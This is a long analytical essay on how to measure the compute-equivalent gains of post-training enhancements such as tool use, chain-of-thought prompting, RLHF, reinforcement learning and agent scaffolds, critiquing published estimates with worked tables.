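Davidson and colleagues put Toolformer's gain above 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates, above 7 on general question answering, and at 1 (no gain) on translation. The scores come from *Toolformer* (2023), which compares the model with GPT-J, the model it builds on, and with GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. The last column below is based on a straight line through the GPT-J and GPT-3 scores, and is only illustrative because the two models come from different families.

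| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 | Gain from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 | About 2 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 12.8 | 17.7 | 22.6 | About 4.5 |
| TEMPLAMA (facts that change over time) | 13.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 | About 75 |
| ASDiv (mathematics word problems) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 | About 4 million |

Toolformer adds 4.9 points on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but its compute-equivalent gain is higher on Natural Questions because GPT-3 leads GPT-J by only 9.8 points there, compared with 22 on TriviaQA. On TEMPLAMA, Toolformer adds only 2.6 points, but that is enough to overtake GPT-3. The improvement on ASDiv is large because Toolformer can use a calculator. The figure of 4 million comes from extrapolating far beyond GPT-3, so only the lower bound of 20 is worth using.

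The bound of 7 for question answering is weaker than it looks, because Toolformer needed only a small improvement to reach it. The bound comes from a comparison with OPT, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and about seven times GPT-J's training compute. Toolformer beat OPT on all three question-answering tests, but plain GPT-J already scored within 2 points of OPT on each.

The rule for comparing pairs of models would have given a misleading answer on translation. The test gives the model an English passage and a question in one of six other languages. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six, which would normally imply a gain above 20. But plain GPT-J beat GPT-3 in all six, mostly because GPT-3 often failed to answer in English as instructed. Compared with GPT-J, Toolformer did better in Spanish, Vietnamese and, very slightly, Hindi, and worse in German, Chinese and Arabic. The translation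 tool helped, but fine-tuning on web text had made the model worse in some languages. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 1 is a fair summary of these results.

The gains from letting a model look up similar passages in a database are equally uneven. They were 9 and 18 on the collection of web text described earlier. Davidson and colleagues found almost no improvement on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, or on Curation Corpus, a set of news summaries. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, every model with the database beat every model without it, so they give a gain of 43, the ratio of the largest model's size to the smallest's. Lifland and colleagues point out that the training corpus contained text very similar to this test. A database is most useful when it holds something close to the passage the model must predict, so the gain of 43 is probably a poor guide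 to gains on other kinds of text.

InstructGPT's gain varies more across tasks than that of any other enhancement in the survey. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations of following instructions, then training it further against a reward model of human preferences. When human judges compared the models' answers, fine-tuning on demonstrations helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and the preference training then helped more than making it a further 130 times larger. Davidson and colleagues multiply these two factors to get a gain above 3,900.

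This multiplication extrapolates beyond the data. Starting from the smallest model in the comparison, with 1.3 billion parameters, a gain of 3,900 implies an unenhanced model about 29 times the size of the largest GPT-3. The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations help large models as much as small ones. Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic because the training directly optimised for human preferences.

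On TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, which gives a gain above 130. The TruthfulQA result is weak evidence, for the same reason as in the WebGPT comparison. On many other language benchmarks InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3.

### Two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the method on several model families, including PaLM. For most of the mathematics tests, they used the same eight solved examples, which they wrote with the reasoning spelled out. The table gives their results for the PaLM models with 62 and 540 billion parameters. The gains in the last column come from a line through the two models' scores without chain-of-thought prompting, with the larger model using about 9 times as much compute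 as the smaller one.

| Test | 62B, plain | 62B, chain of thought | 540B, plain | Gain from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | About 200 |
| MAWPS | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | About 10 |
| ASDiv | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | About 1.7 |
| SVAMP | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | About 0.9 |
| AQuA | 25.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 | About 33 million |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds about 20 points on GSM8K and 18.5 on MAWPS, but its compute-equivalent gain is about twenty times higher on GSM8K, where the larger model leads the smaller one by only 8 points, compared with 17 on MAWPS. The enormous gain calculated for AQuA is meaningless. The prompting lowered the score there, but the larger model also scored slightly lower than the smaller one, so the formula divides one negative number by another.

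Davidson and colleagues use the ratio between the two models instead of these extrapolations. They estimate a gain of about 9 on GSM8K and MAWPS, and lower gains on the other mathematics tests. Their estimate is 9 for judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, and more than 67 for joining the last letters of the words in a name. Wei and colleagues call the last-letter exercise a toy task because the examples in the prompt show the exact steps and the model only has to repeat them with new names.

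The second estimate uses data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. The study used eight multiple-choice datasets on which the researchers expected reasoning to help. The table shows the scores of the study's 175-billion-parameter model next to the gains that Davidson and colleagues calculated for a 52-billion-parameter model.

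| Dataset | 175B, no reasoning | 175B, chain of thought | Gain at 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 0.05 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 1.5 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 1.4 |

Seven of the gains lie between 1.2 and 2. The eighth, 0.05 on AQuA, is meaningless because, as discussed earlier, it comes from a downward-sloping line. It implies that the prompting raised the smaller model's score by about two and a half times the drop in score from the smaller model to the larger. AQuA therefore has the lowest gain in the table, even though it is the dataset where the prompting helped the 175-billion-parameter model most, by 15 points.

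HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage, has the highest gain, even though chain-of-thought prompting lowered the larger model's score by almost 5 points. Either the prompting helps the smaller model and hurts the larger one, or the line through two points is misleading here too.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why the second set of gains is so much lower. One is that the tasks, apart from AQuA, involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation. The PaLM results support this, because even within that family the gain falls from about 200 on GSM8K to below 2 on ASDiv. Wei and colleagues also found that the method did little or nothing for single-step problems. On the easiest part of MAWPS, it lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 90.9 to 88.8.

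Davidson and colleagues' other reason is that Lanham and colleagues' models were probably less undertrained than PaLM. The largest PaLM model saw only 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with about 13 for the middle-sized one, which inflates the gains measured on PaLM. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Davidson and colleagues had no details of how Lanham and colleagues' models were pretrained and inferred better training from the paper's date. They also assumed that the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models saw the same number of tokens. If so, the larger one saw less than a third as many tokens per parameter and may have been undertrained itself.

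We can't tell from the published results which reason matters more. That would require testing both sets of models on the same tasks, and the only dataset the two papers share is AQuA, where the baseline falls with model size in both. The prompts also differed, since Wei and colleagues gave worked examples, while Lanham and colleagues had the model begin its answer with "Let's think step by step". The models Lanham and colleagues used had already been trained on human preferences, so their baseline was not a plain pretrained model.

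### How the choice of benchmarks raises published gains

Developers want to show what a technique can do, so they test it where they expect it to add many points, which raises Δ. They also tend to invent techniques for tasks that larger models still handle badly, which lowers b. Wei and colleagues, for example, started from the observation that ordinary prompting works poorly on reasoning tasks and often improves little with scale. Choosing such a problem makes a high compute-equivalent gain likely before the experiment begins. Wei and colleagues later say that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large and the scaling curve is fairly flat. A flat curve would raise the compute-equivalent gain even if the prompting added no more points than it does on other tasks.

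Selection can have a large effect. Suppose a technique has a median gain of 3 across all reasonable tests, and its gains typically vary by a factor of 4 in either direction (a normal distribution in the base-10 logarithm, with a standard deviation of 0.6). If a researcher tries ten tests, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the median, a gain of about 25. A survey that keeps only the most favourable benchmark would report that figure instead of the median.

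Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, also has very different gains on different tasks. Davidson and colleagues list a gain above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, but only about 2 on two other tests. Lifland and colleagues counted eight further results, of which two were above 200 and six were between 1 and 2.

Lanham and colleagues had no prompting technique to promote, which makes their data a useful check on the earlier results. But they too chose tasks they expected to benefit from reasoning, so even gains of 1.2 to 2 may overstate the gain on tasks picked at random.

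### One figure for an average task

Forecasters often need a single number for each technique. Lifland and colleagues adjusted published gains to fit a hypothetical "average task" so they could estimate how much more dangerous a leaked or openly released model might become as people found new enhancements. They chose five kinds of test that seemed most relevant to risk: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and collections of many benchmarks. They counted a fifth of the published gain for a technique that helps with only one of the five, and two fifths for one that helps with two.

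"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates a gain of 8 for WebGPT's browsing. This is the gain of 20 on question answering multiplied by two fifths, since browsing should help with some other tasks too. The paper gives about 7 for Toolformer, 2 for retrieval from a database and 30 for InstructGPT. For chain-of-thought prompting it uses 3, a compromise between the two estimates, and says it is debatable which is more relevant.

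They call the rule very naive, and they don't apply it consistently. The verifier for mathematics problems has a gain of 26 on one kind of test, so the rule would give about 5, but they reduce it only to 20. Dividing by five is also awkward because a gain of 1, not 0, means no effect. A technique that doubles effective training compute on one kind of task and does nothing elsewhere would get a gain of 0.4, which would mean that it made the model worse.

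There are several reasonable ways to average the gains, and they give different results. The two invented tests at the start of this section have gains of 10 and 100,000. Their ordinary average is about 50,000, while averaging the logarithms gives 1,000. A third method averages the scores first. The enhancement then adds 10 points to the average score and a tenfold increase in compute adds 6, so the gain is 10^(10/6), or about 46. This method stays closest to the definition, since it measures how much more pretraining would raise the average score by the same amount. It also prevents one flat curve from dominating the result. But the gain still depends on which tests go into the average and how much weight each one gets.

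Lifland and colleagues share many of these doubts. They say the average task is not well defined and published results may overstate gains on typical tasks. They also warn that a high gain may show only that compute doesn't help much, and that the gain could become infinite where larger models do worse. They recommend studying a specific domain through its own benchmarks, and they tentatively prefer trends in raw scores for longer-term forecasts. Their figures are best read as informed guesses about how widely each technique applies.

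### Rough estimates in aggregate

Davidson and colleagues reply that their estimates are still informative in aggregate, partly because researchers can correct or exclude the worst cases, such as benchmarks where extra compute doesn't help. They argue that the remaining estimates show that enhancements can cheaply deliver improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pretraining compute.

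Averaging the estimates reduces the error if their errors are mostly independent. Suppose each of fourteen estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.5. But if every paper chose its benchmarks in a way that tripled the gain, the mean would also be three times too high, however many papers the survey included.

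The reply therefore better supports a modest claim about tasks that suit each technique. Eight of the survey's fourteen estimates are above 20 on their most favourable benchmark, so those eight would still be above 5 if selection had inflated every figure fourfold. They might not stay above 5 if the inflation were sixfold, which is roughly the ratio between the two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, because a gain of 20 would then fall to about 3.

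## How the gain changes with the size of the base model

Even on a single benchmark, an enhancement's gain can differ greatly between a small model and a large one. Davidson and colleagues report gains from base models of very different sizes. If gains generally rise with scale, a technique tested on a model with 500 billion parameters will look better than an equally good one tested on a model with 6 billion.

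### When one number is enough

Let f be the baseline curve, as before, and f* the curve for models with the enhancement. On a plot of score against the logarithm of compute, the gain is the horizontal distance from the enhanced curve to the baseline. It is the same at every size only if the enhanced curve is the baseline shifted sideways by a fixed distance:

f*(C) = f(k × C), which gives CEG = k for every C

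If both curves are straight lines, the gain is constant as long as they have the same slope. If the baseline is curved, an enhancement that adds the same number of points everywhere does not have a constant gain. For example, if an enhancement always adds 10 points to the logistic baseline from the section on curve fitting, with a steepness of 1.5 and a midpoint of 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is about 2.4 at 10²³ FLOP, 1.9 at 10²⁴ and 4.0 at 10²⁵. It is smallest at the midpoint because the baseline is steepest there.

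When two straight lines have different slopes, the gain is a function of compute. Write x for the logarithm of compute relative to some starting budget, a + b·x for the baseline and a* + b*·x for the enhanced line. Then

log₁₀(CEG) = (a* − a) / b + (b*/b − 1) × x

The gain grows with compute if the enhanced line is steeper than the baseline, and shrinks if it is shallower.

### Gain and saving

Once the gain depends on scale, there are two ways to define it, which Davidson and colleagues call equally valid. One is the definition used so far. The other is the saving, or how many times less compute an enhanced model would need to match the unenhanced one:

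saving = C / f*⁻¹(f(C))

Suppose the baseline score is 20 + 10 × log₁₀(C / 10²²) and the enhanced score is 20 + 15 × log₁₀(C / 10²²).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Baseline score | Enhanced score | Gain | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 50 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10²⁶ | 60 | 80 | 100 | About 22 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the enhanced model scores 50. The baseline model reaches that score only at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 10. The baseline model scores 40 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the enhanced model reaches that score at about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the saving is a factor of 4.6. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 100 and the saving is a factor of about 22.

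The saving for a large model is the gain for the smaller model that matches it. In the example, the gain at 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP is also 4.6. At any given budget, the saving is therefore lower than the gain if the gain rises with scale, and higher if the gain falls. For instance, if the enhanced line were 30 + 8 × log₁₀(C / 10²²), the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would be 4.0 and the saving 5.6.

The gain and the saving also differ greatly in real data. The curves fitted earlier for chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K give the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 a gain of about 71 but a saving of only about 10. The saving is much better supported because it compares two existing models, whereas the gain is extrapolated. The 7-billion-parameter model with the prompting scores about 17 per cent, the same as the 70-billion-parameter model without it.

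### Pretraining methods that gain with scale

The most detailed measurements of how the gain changes with scale are for pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues define the CEG function g(C) as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method that uses compute C, so the new method needs C / g(C).

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained both on the same web text, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers and from 1.6 million to 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then fitted power laws to the best loss at each compute budget, with an irreducible loss of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases.

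The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels typical of 2017, the extrapolated gain is about 77.

Most of the other changes tested had nearly the same effect at every scale. A transformer without four refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Switching between two common optimisers also barely changed the exponent.

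A gain can also fall and then rise as compute increases. Gundlach et al. calculated how much compute researchers save by switching from Kaplan et al.'s advice on splitting compute between parameters and tokens to Hoffmann et al.'s. Their formula gives a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1 at 10¹⁸, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴, so a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP alone would have shown little benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues combine their results with a published estimate for mixture-of-experts models and put the total improvement over the LSTM at 3,360-fold for 2023 compute levels, which they take as 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The move to the transformer and the better split of compute together contribute a factor of about 1,300.

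The factor of 1,300 appears to be a gain, even though the paper's formal definition describes a saving. According to the published coefficients, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an early-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, while a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using about 230 times less compute. Both figures are approximate because the coefficients are rounded, but they differ about sixfold, and only the first is close to 1,300.

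The extrapolation adds more uncertainty. The largest experimental runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is much more certain than the estimate of its size in 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise describes many past improvements in pretraining as scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over earlier methods in reducing loss grows with compute.

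These are all changes to pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or scaffolds, though they think both could depend on scale. The method of comparing two curves carries over directly to post-training enhancements, but the exponents and the direction of the change do not.

Their warning about baselines also applies to post-training enhancements. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against the LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer. The gain from an enhancement could likewise rise every year because developers apply it to larger models, even if nobody improves the technique.

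### Reinforcement learning from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The best direct evidence on an enhancement comes from *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The paper applied the same reinforcement learning to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. It then tested the models on 500 similar problems held out of training.

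They define the test loss L as the share of problems the model gets wrong. For a model with N parameters and compute X spent on reinforcement learning, they found that

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level for each size, and k(N) measures how quickly the model learns. As N grows, k(N) rises towards the limit K_max. One fit for the base models gives a K_max of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13.1 billion. With those values, ten times as much reinforcement learning reduces wrong answers by about 1 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters, 10 per cent at 7 billion, 20 per cent at 32 billion and 23 per cent at 72 billion. Larger models therefore learn faster, but the advantage levels off beyond 32 billion parameters.

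The learning rate k(N) can't be read as a compute-equivalent gain, because X is the compute used for reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Calculating a gain also requires the scores before and after this training. The table gives the scores after training and the largest improvement that Tan and colleagues estimate from a second curve, fitted to the first 30 per cent of each training run.

| Base model | Largest improvement (points) | Score after training (%) |
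|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7 | 18 |
| 7B | 19 | 34 |
| 14B | 25 | 45 |
| 32B | 33 | 54 |
| 72B | 31 | 61 |

Subtracting one column from the other gives rough scores before training: 11 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model, 15 for the 7-billion, 20 for the 14-billion and 30 for the 72-billion. After training, the 3-billion model scores about as well as an 11-billion model would without it. If all sizes were pretrained on the same number of tokens, its compute-equivalent gain is about 4. The trained 7-billion model scores slightly higher than the 72-billion model did before training, so its gain is probably 10 or more.

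Beyond 7 billion parameters, the family has no untrained model good enough to give a point estimate of the gain. The saving can still be calculated, and for the 72-billion-parameter model it is a factor of roughly 10. These figures depend on an extrapolated improvement, part of which may just come from learning to present answers in the required format. But they suggest that the gain rises with size, at least up to 7 billion parameters.

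In their preprint, Tan and colleagues (2025) suggest that larger models improve more because pretraining has given them richer knowledge that reinforcement learning can use. They also report that larger models generally wrote longer answers, except for the 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the extra improvement may come from more inference compute.

The same formula fitted four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, with a lower limit K_max of about 0.09. Outside mathematics, scores on programming and science questions hardly changed at any size, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The gain from the same training can therefore rise with model size on one benchmark and fall below 1 on another.

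### Where other enhancements start and stop working

Some enhancements work only if the base model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting and Toolformer both did little for small models, and Davidson and colleagues expect new enhancements to become usable as models grow. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) applied the same training recipes to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on a chess task. Without prior fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome left the smallest model's accuracy at zero, because the model never learned to produce a valid answer. The same model learned steadily when it was fine-tuned first.

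Other enhancements don't work on the strongest models. Orca was trained on the answers of a stronger model, and the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. Davidson and colleagues say that the technique therefore can't improve the largest existing models, so a gain of 10 for a 13-billion-parameter model isn't evidence of a gain for a leading one.

The kind of improvement can also change with model size. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained models of several sizes on three benchmarks. At 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training mainly supplied basic skills, such as writing valid commands to tools, and let the models solve tasks they had never solved. At the largest sizes, it mainly made the models more consistent. Given enough attempts at each task, the large base models often solved more tasks than their post-trained versions did. Post-training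 a large model might therefore have a high gain on a test that allows one attempt but a gain below 1 on a test that counts the best of many attempts.

Two base models of the same size can respond quite differently to post-training, so size is not the only property that matters. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined eighteen post-training runs on two base models with 1.5 billion parameters each, using up to 1,532 competition problems. Runs that started from the same model largely agreed on which hard problems improved, but the correlation between the two models was only 0.25.

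The gain also depends on how much post-training the model has already had. In *Thomson* (2026), a method that draws on four answers to each question added 6.1 points to the average score of Qwen3.5-397B as released, but only 2.0 points to a version with the same number of parameters and further training. Leading models have usually had extensive post-training, so a gain measured on a plain base model may overstate what the technique would add to them.

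### Quoting a gain for a frontier model

Researchers usually test enhancements on models that need little compute to run, while forecasters and safety evaluators care most about frontier models, the most capable available. For example, the mathematics verifier's gain of 26 in the survey comes from a GPT-3 model trained with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than the largest recent training runs.

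Even a weak dependence on scale would change the gain considerably over that range. If the gain grew by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, 26 would become about 63. If it shrank by a fifth each time, 26 would become about 11. If it grew as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which roughly doubles with each tenfold increase, it would exceed 400. The original experiment gives a gain at only one size, so we can't use it to tell which of these possibilities is right.

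Anyone reporting a gain should therefore give the base model's name and training compute, its scores with and without the enhancement, and whether the figure is a gain or a saving. With results at three or more sizes, a researcher can fit a curve to each set of scores and report how much the gain changes for each tenfold increase in compute, along with an error range and the range of sizes tested. The range of sizes matters more than the number of models, because three closely spaced sizes give a poor estimate of how the gain changes.

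For a frontier model, the saving is usually the better figure to report because measuring it only requires smaller models with the enhancement, while measuring the gain would require an unenhanced model larger than any that exists. If the gain appears to rise with size, the saving is also a cautious lower estimate of the gain at the frontier. If the gain appears to fall with size, the saving is too high an estimate, and an evaluator would have to test the enhancement on the frontier model itself and report the improvement in points.

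## When no unenhanced model matches the enhanced one

Sometimes no unenhanced model reaches the enhanced score, so researchers cannot read C′ from an existing model. The matching model may simply be larger than any trained so far. Alternatively, more pretraining may not raise the score, or a language model may be unable to attempt the task on its own. Researchers can report different things in each case.

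### The baseline still rises at its largest model

If unenhanced scores are still rising at the largest model, and the enhanced score is higher than all of them, the data give only a lower bound on the gain, which is the largest model's compute divided by the base model's. When the enhancement is applied to the largest model, this bound is 1, however much the enhancement helps. This was the case for GPT-4 with the LATS scaffold on HumanEval, so the gains of 19 and 53 calculated earlier both depend on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond GPT-4.

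The smaller GPT-3.5 scored 86.9 per cent with LATS. Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 10, because GPT-4 scored lower without a scaffold and took about ten times as much compute to train. This bound is slightly uncertain, since one of the four GPT-4 scores that Lifland and colleagues collected is slightly higher, at 87 per cent.

A point estimate needs an assumption about how scores rise beyond GPT-4. The three curves below all pass exactly through GPT-3.5's score of 48.1 per cent and GPT-4's average of 79 per cent. They use outside estimates of compute, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

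| Assumed curve | Compute needed for 86.9% (FLOP) | Gain for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | About 18 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | About 25 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 90% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | About 55 |

If the ceiling were 85 per cent, no amount of compute would be enough, and we can't rule that out from the two scores. Anyone who publishes a point estimate should therefore state the assumed shape and ceiling, and how far C′ lies beyond the largest model in the data.

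Researchers who estimate a gain from an imagined larger training run should also say what that run may change. Lifland and colleagues ask whether scaling up means only adding chips, even across several orders of magnitude. If so, they expect gains to become very high quickly, since nobody would scale up a training run that way in practice. If some adjustments are allowed, researchers have to decide which ones count as new algorithms.

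They also suggest testing whether an extrapolation is plausible by asking if any enhancement could make a much weaker model match a much stronger one. They think it practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit the gain there to less than 10,000. This limit is based on judgement rather than measurement, but a similar check would have cast doubt on Minerva's figure of 1,200,000.

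### Flat, falling and saturated baselines

If the baseline levels off below the enhanced score, no amount of pretraining compute is enough to reach that score, so the gain is infinite. The gain can also be infinite when larger models score lower than smaller ones, although the straight-line formula then gives a finite number, such as the 0.05 on AQuA.

Calling the gain infinite implies that no amount of compute would let an unenhanced model match the enhanced one, but experiments test only a few amounts. Some scores fall as models grow and later recover. It is safer to report the gain as undefined over the tested range, and to state that range and the scores with and without the enhancement.

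Often the data can't show whether a curve is flat. Suppose an enhancement adds 10 points and the baseline rises 4 points per order of magnitude, with a standard error of 2.5. The central estimate of the gain is 10^(10/4), or about 320, but the 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from −0.9 to 8.9. The steepest slope in that interval gives a gain of about 13, and because the interval includes zero, the gain has no upper limit. "Above 13" is therefore a much better summary of the result than "320".

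A saturated test causes the same problem at the top of the scale. Suppose an unenhanced model answers 198 of 200 questions correctly, and the baseline is the logistic curve used in earlier examples, with a steepness of 1.5. An enhancement that adds one correct answer has a gain of about 2.9. One that adds two produces a perfect score, which the curve never reaches, so its gain is infinite. Fixing this requires a harder test.

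Leaving out tests with flat baselines, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, makes the remaining figures easier to interpret, but it can also remove the tasks on which an enhancement matters most. For example, Epoch AI found that reasoning models scored far higher on the mock AIME than models without reasoning training, which were improving fairly slowly. If the models without reasoning training had stopped improving, the test would have been left out of the study.

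A median can include infinite gains because it depends only on their rank, but an average can't include them. If a technique has gains of 2, 4, 8 and 30 on four tests and an infinite gain on a fifth, the median is 8. Without the fifth test, it would be 6.

### Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt

Without a scaffold, a language model can't open a web page, run a program or move laboratory equipment, so it scores zero at every size on tasks that require these actions. This flat baseline is therefore not evidence about what pretraining teaches. Lifland and colleagues doubt that even a GPT-6 without internet access could beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting on the internet.

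Davidson and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain for many agents because no unenhanced model could match them. One of their examples combines several copies of GPT-4 with a robot that handles liquids. Given a short instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system searches the web, designs a procedure and writes code for the robot. No amount of extra pretraining would let a model without web access or a robot do the same, so a compute-equivalent gain would not measure how good the system is.

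Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, the only two techniques without a gain in the survey's summary table, are different because the survey lacked enough data to estimate one. Tree of Thoughts has a model propose several possible next steps, judge them, and search through the resulting tree. One of its tests is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A bare model can attempt this in plain text, so testing plain prompting at several model sizes would have supplied a baseline.

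Parsel has a model break a programming problem into small functions, write several versions of each, and search for a combination that passes the tests. It solved 25.5 per cent of the problems in the APPS benchmark, while neither AlphaCode nor OpenAI's Codex solved more than 14.5 per cent. The survey again had no usable way to relate these scores to training compute.

Lifland and colleagues did estimate a gain for Parsel on HumanEval, where a baseline curve was available. Parsel combined with CodeT, which has the model write its own tests, raised GPT-4's score from an average of 79 to 85.1 per cent, and they put the gain at about 7. Dividing the compute the curve gives for 85.1 per cent by GPT-4's actual compute produces a similar figure, but this counts GPT-4's lead over the curve as part of Parsel's gain. Using the curve's compute for both scores gives only about 2.3.

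### Comparing one agent with another

For tasks that need an agent, Davidson and colleagues propose comparing two agent designs on the same benchmark. If f_A(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C and run with design A, and f_B(C) is its score with design B, then the gain of B over A is

CEG(B over A) = f_A⁻¹(f_B(C)) / C

The compute-equivalent gain of design B over design A is how much more pretraining compute a model with design A would need to match one with design B. Both designs let the model use tools, so neither score stays at zero merely because the model lacks them.

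On HotpotQA, Reflexion with GPT-3.5 scored about 20 points higher than ReAct, and Lifland and colleagues estimate its gain over ReAct at 22. But they used the slope for plain prompting, 15, whereas the formula requires the slope for ReAct, 10.6. With the ReAct slope, the gain would be 10^(20/10.6), or about 77, though even this estimate rests on only two models.

The comparison can also fail when tasks are too hard. One study in the survey tested four agent designs on tasks related to autonomous replication. The agents could generally solve the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer for a password, but none completed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. If both designs score zero, the formula can't be used to calculate a gain. The tasks must be easy enough for design A to succeed sometimes, and to succeed more often with larger models.

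Developers now also train models inside a particular scaffold, which makes it harder to compare scaffolds fairly by swapping them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming-software company Cursor, describes a programming model trained by reinforcement learning in the same scaffold, with equivalent tools, that customers use. If Composer 2 did worse in an unfamiliar scaffold, the cause might be the scaffold's poor design or the model's lack of training in it. A fair test would use models trained in neither scaffold, or train a separate copy of the model in each.

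Even a perfect comparison leaves out the value of giving the model tools at all. The measured gain also depends on the reference design, so it will usually be larger over a crude agent than over a good one.

### Training runs that nobody could carry out

Even a finite C′ may describe what Epoch AI calls "a purely fictional hypothetical", a run that needs more text than exists. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter shows how much data such a run would need. Putting N = D / 20 into the formula C = 6 × N × D gives

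C = 0.3 × D², so D = √(C / 0.3)

The number of tokens therefore grows with the square root of the gain. The table compares a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run.

| Gain | Tokens needed, base of 10²⁴ FLOP | Tokens needed, base of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 trillion | 41 trillion |
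| 10 | 5.8 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 100 | 18 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 1,000 | 58 trillion | 1,290 trillion |

For comparison, DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A gain of 100 implies a run on slightly more text than V3's for the smaller base model, and about 28 times as much as V3's for the larger one. Whether a run is feasible thus depends on C′, not on the size of the gain. If a developer could gather 100 trillion suitable tokens, for example, the largest compute-optimal run would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would allow a gain of 3,000 for the smaller model but only 6 for the larger one.

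A developer could exceed this limit by repeating text, making the model larger than the compute-optimal size, or generating synthetic text. The first two would presumably give less improvement per extra FLOP, and all three would take the model off the baseline curve used to calculate C′.

Chips are also a limit, though a more temporary one. An autumn 2025 article on the news site Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of the chips then in use and did not expect a pretraining run of that size before 2027.

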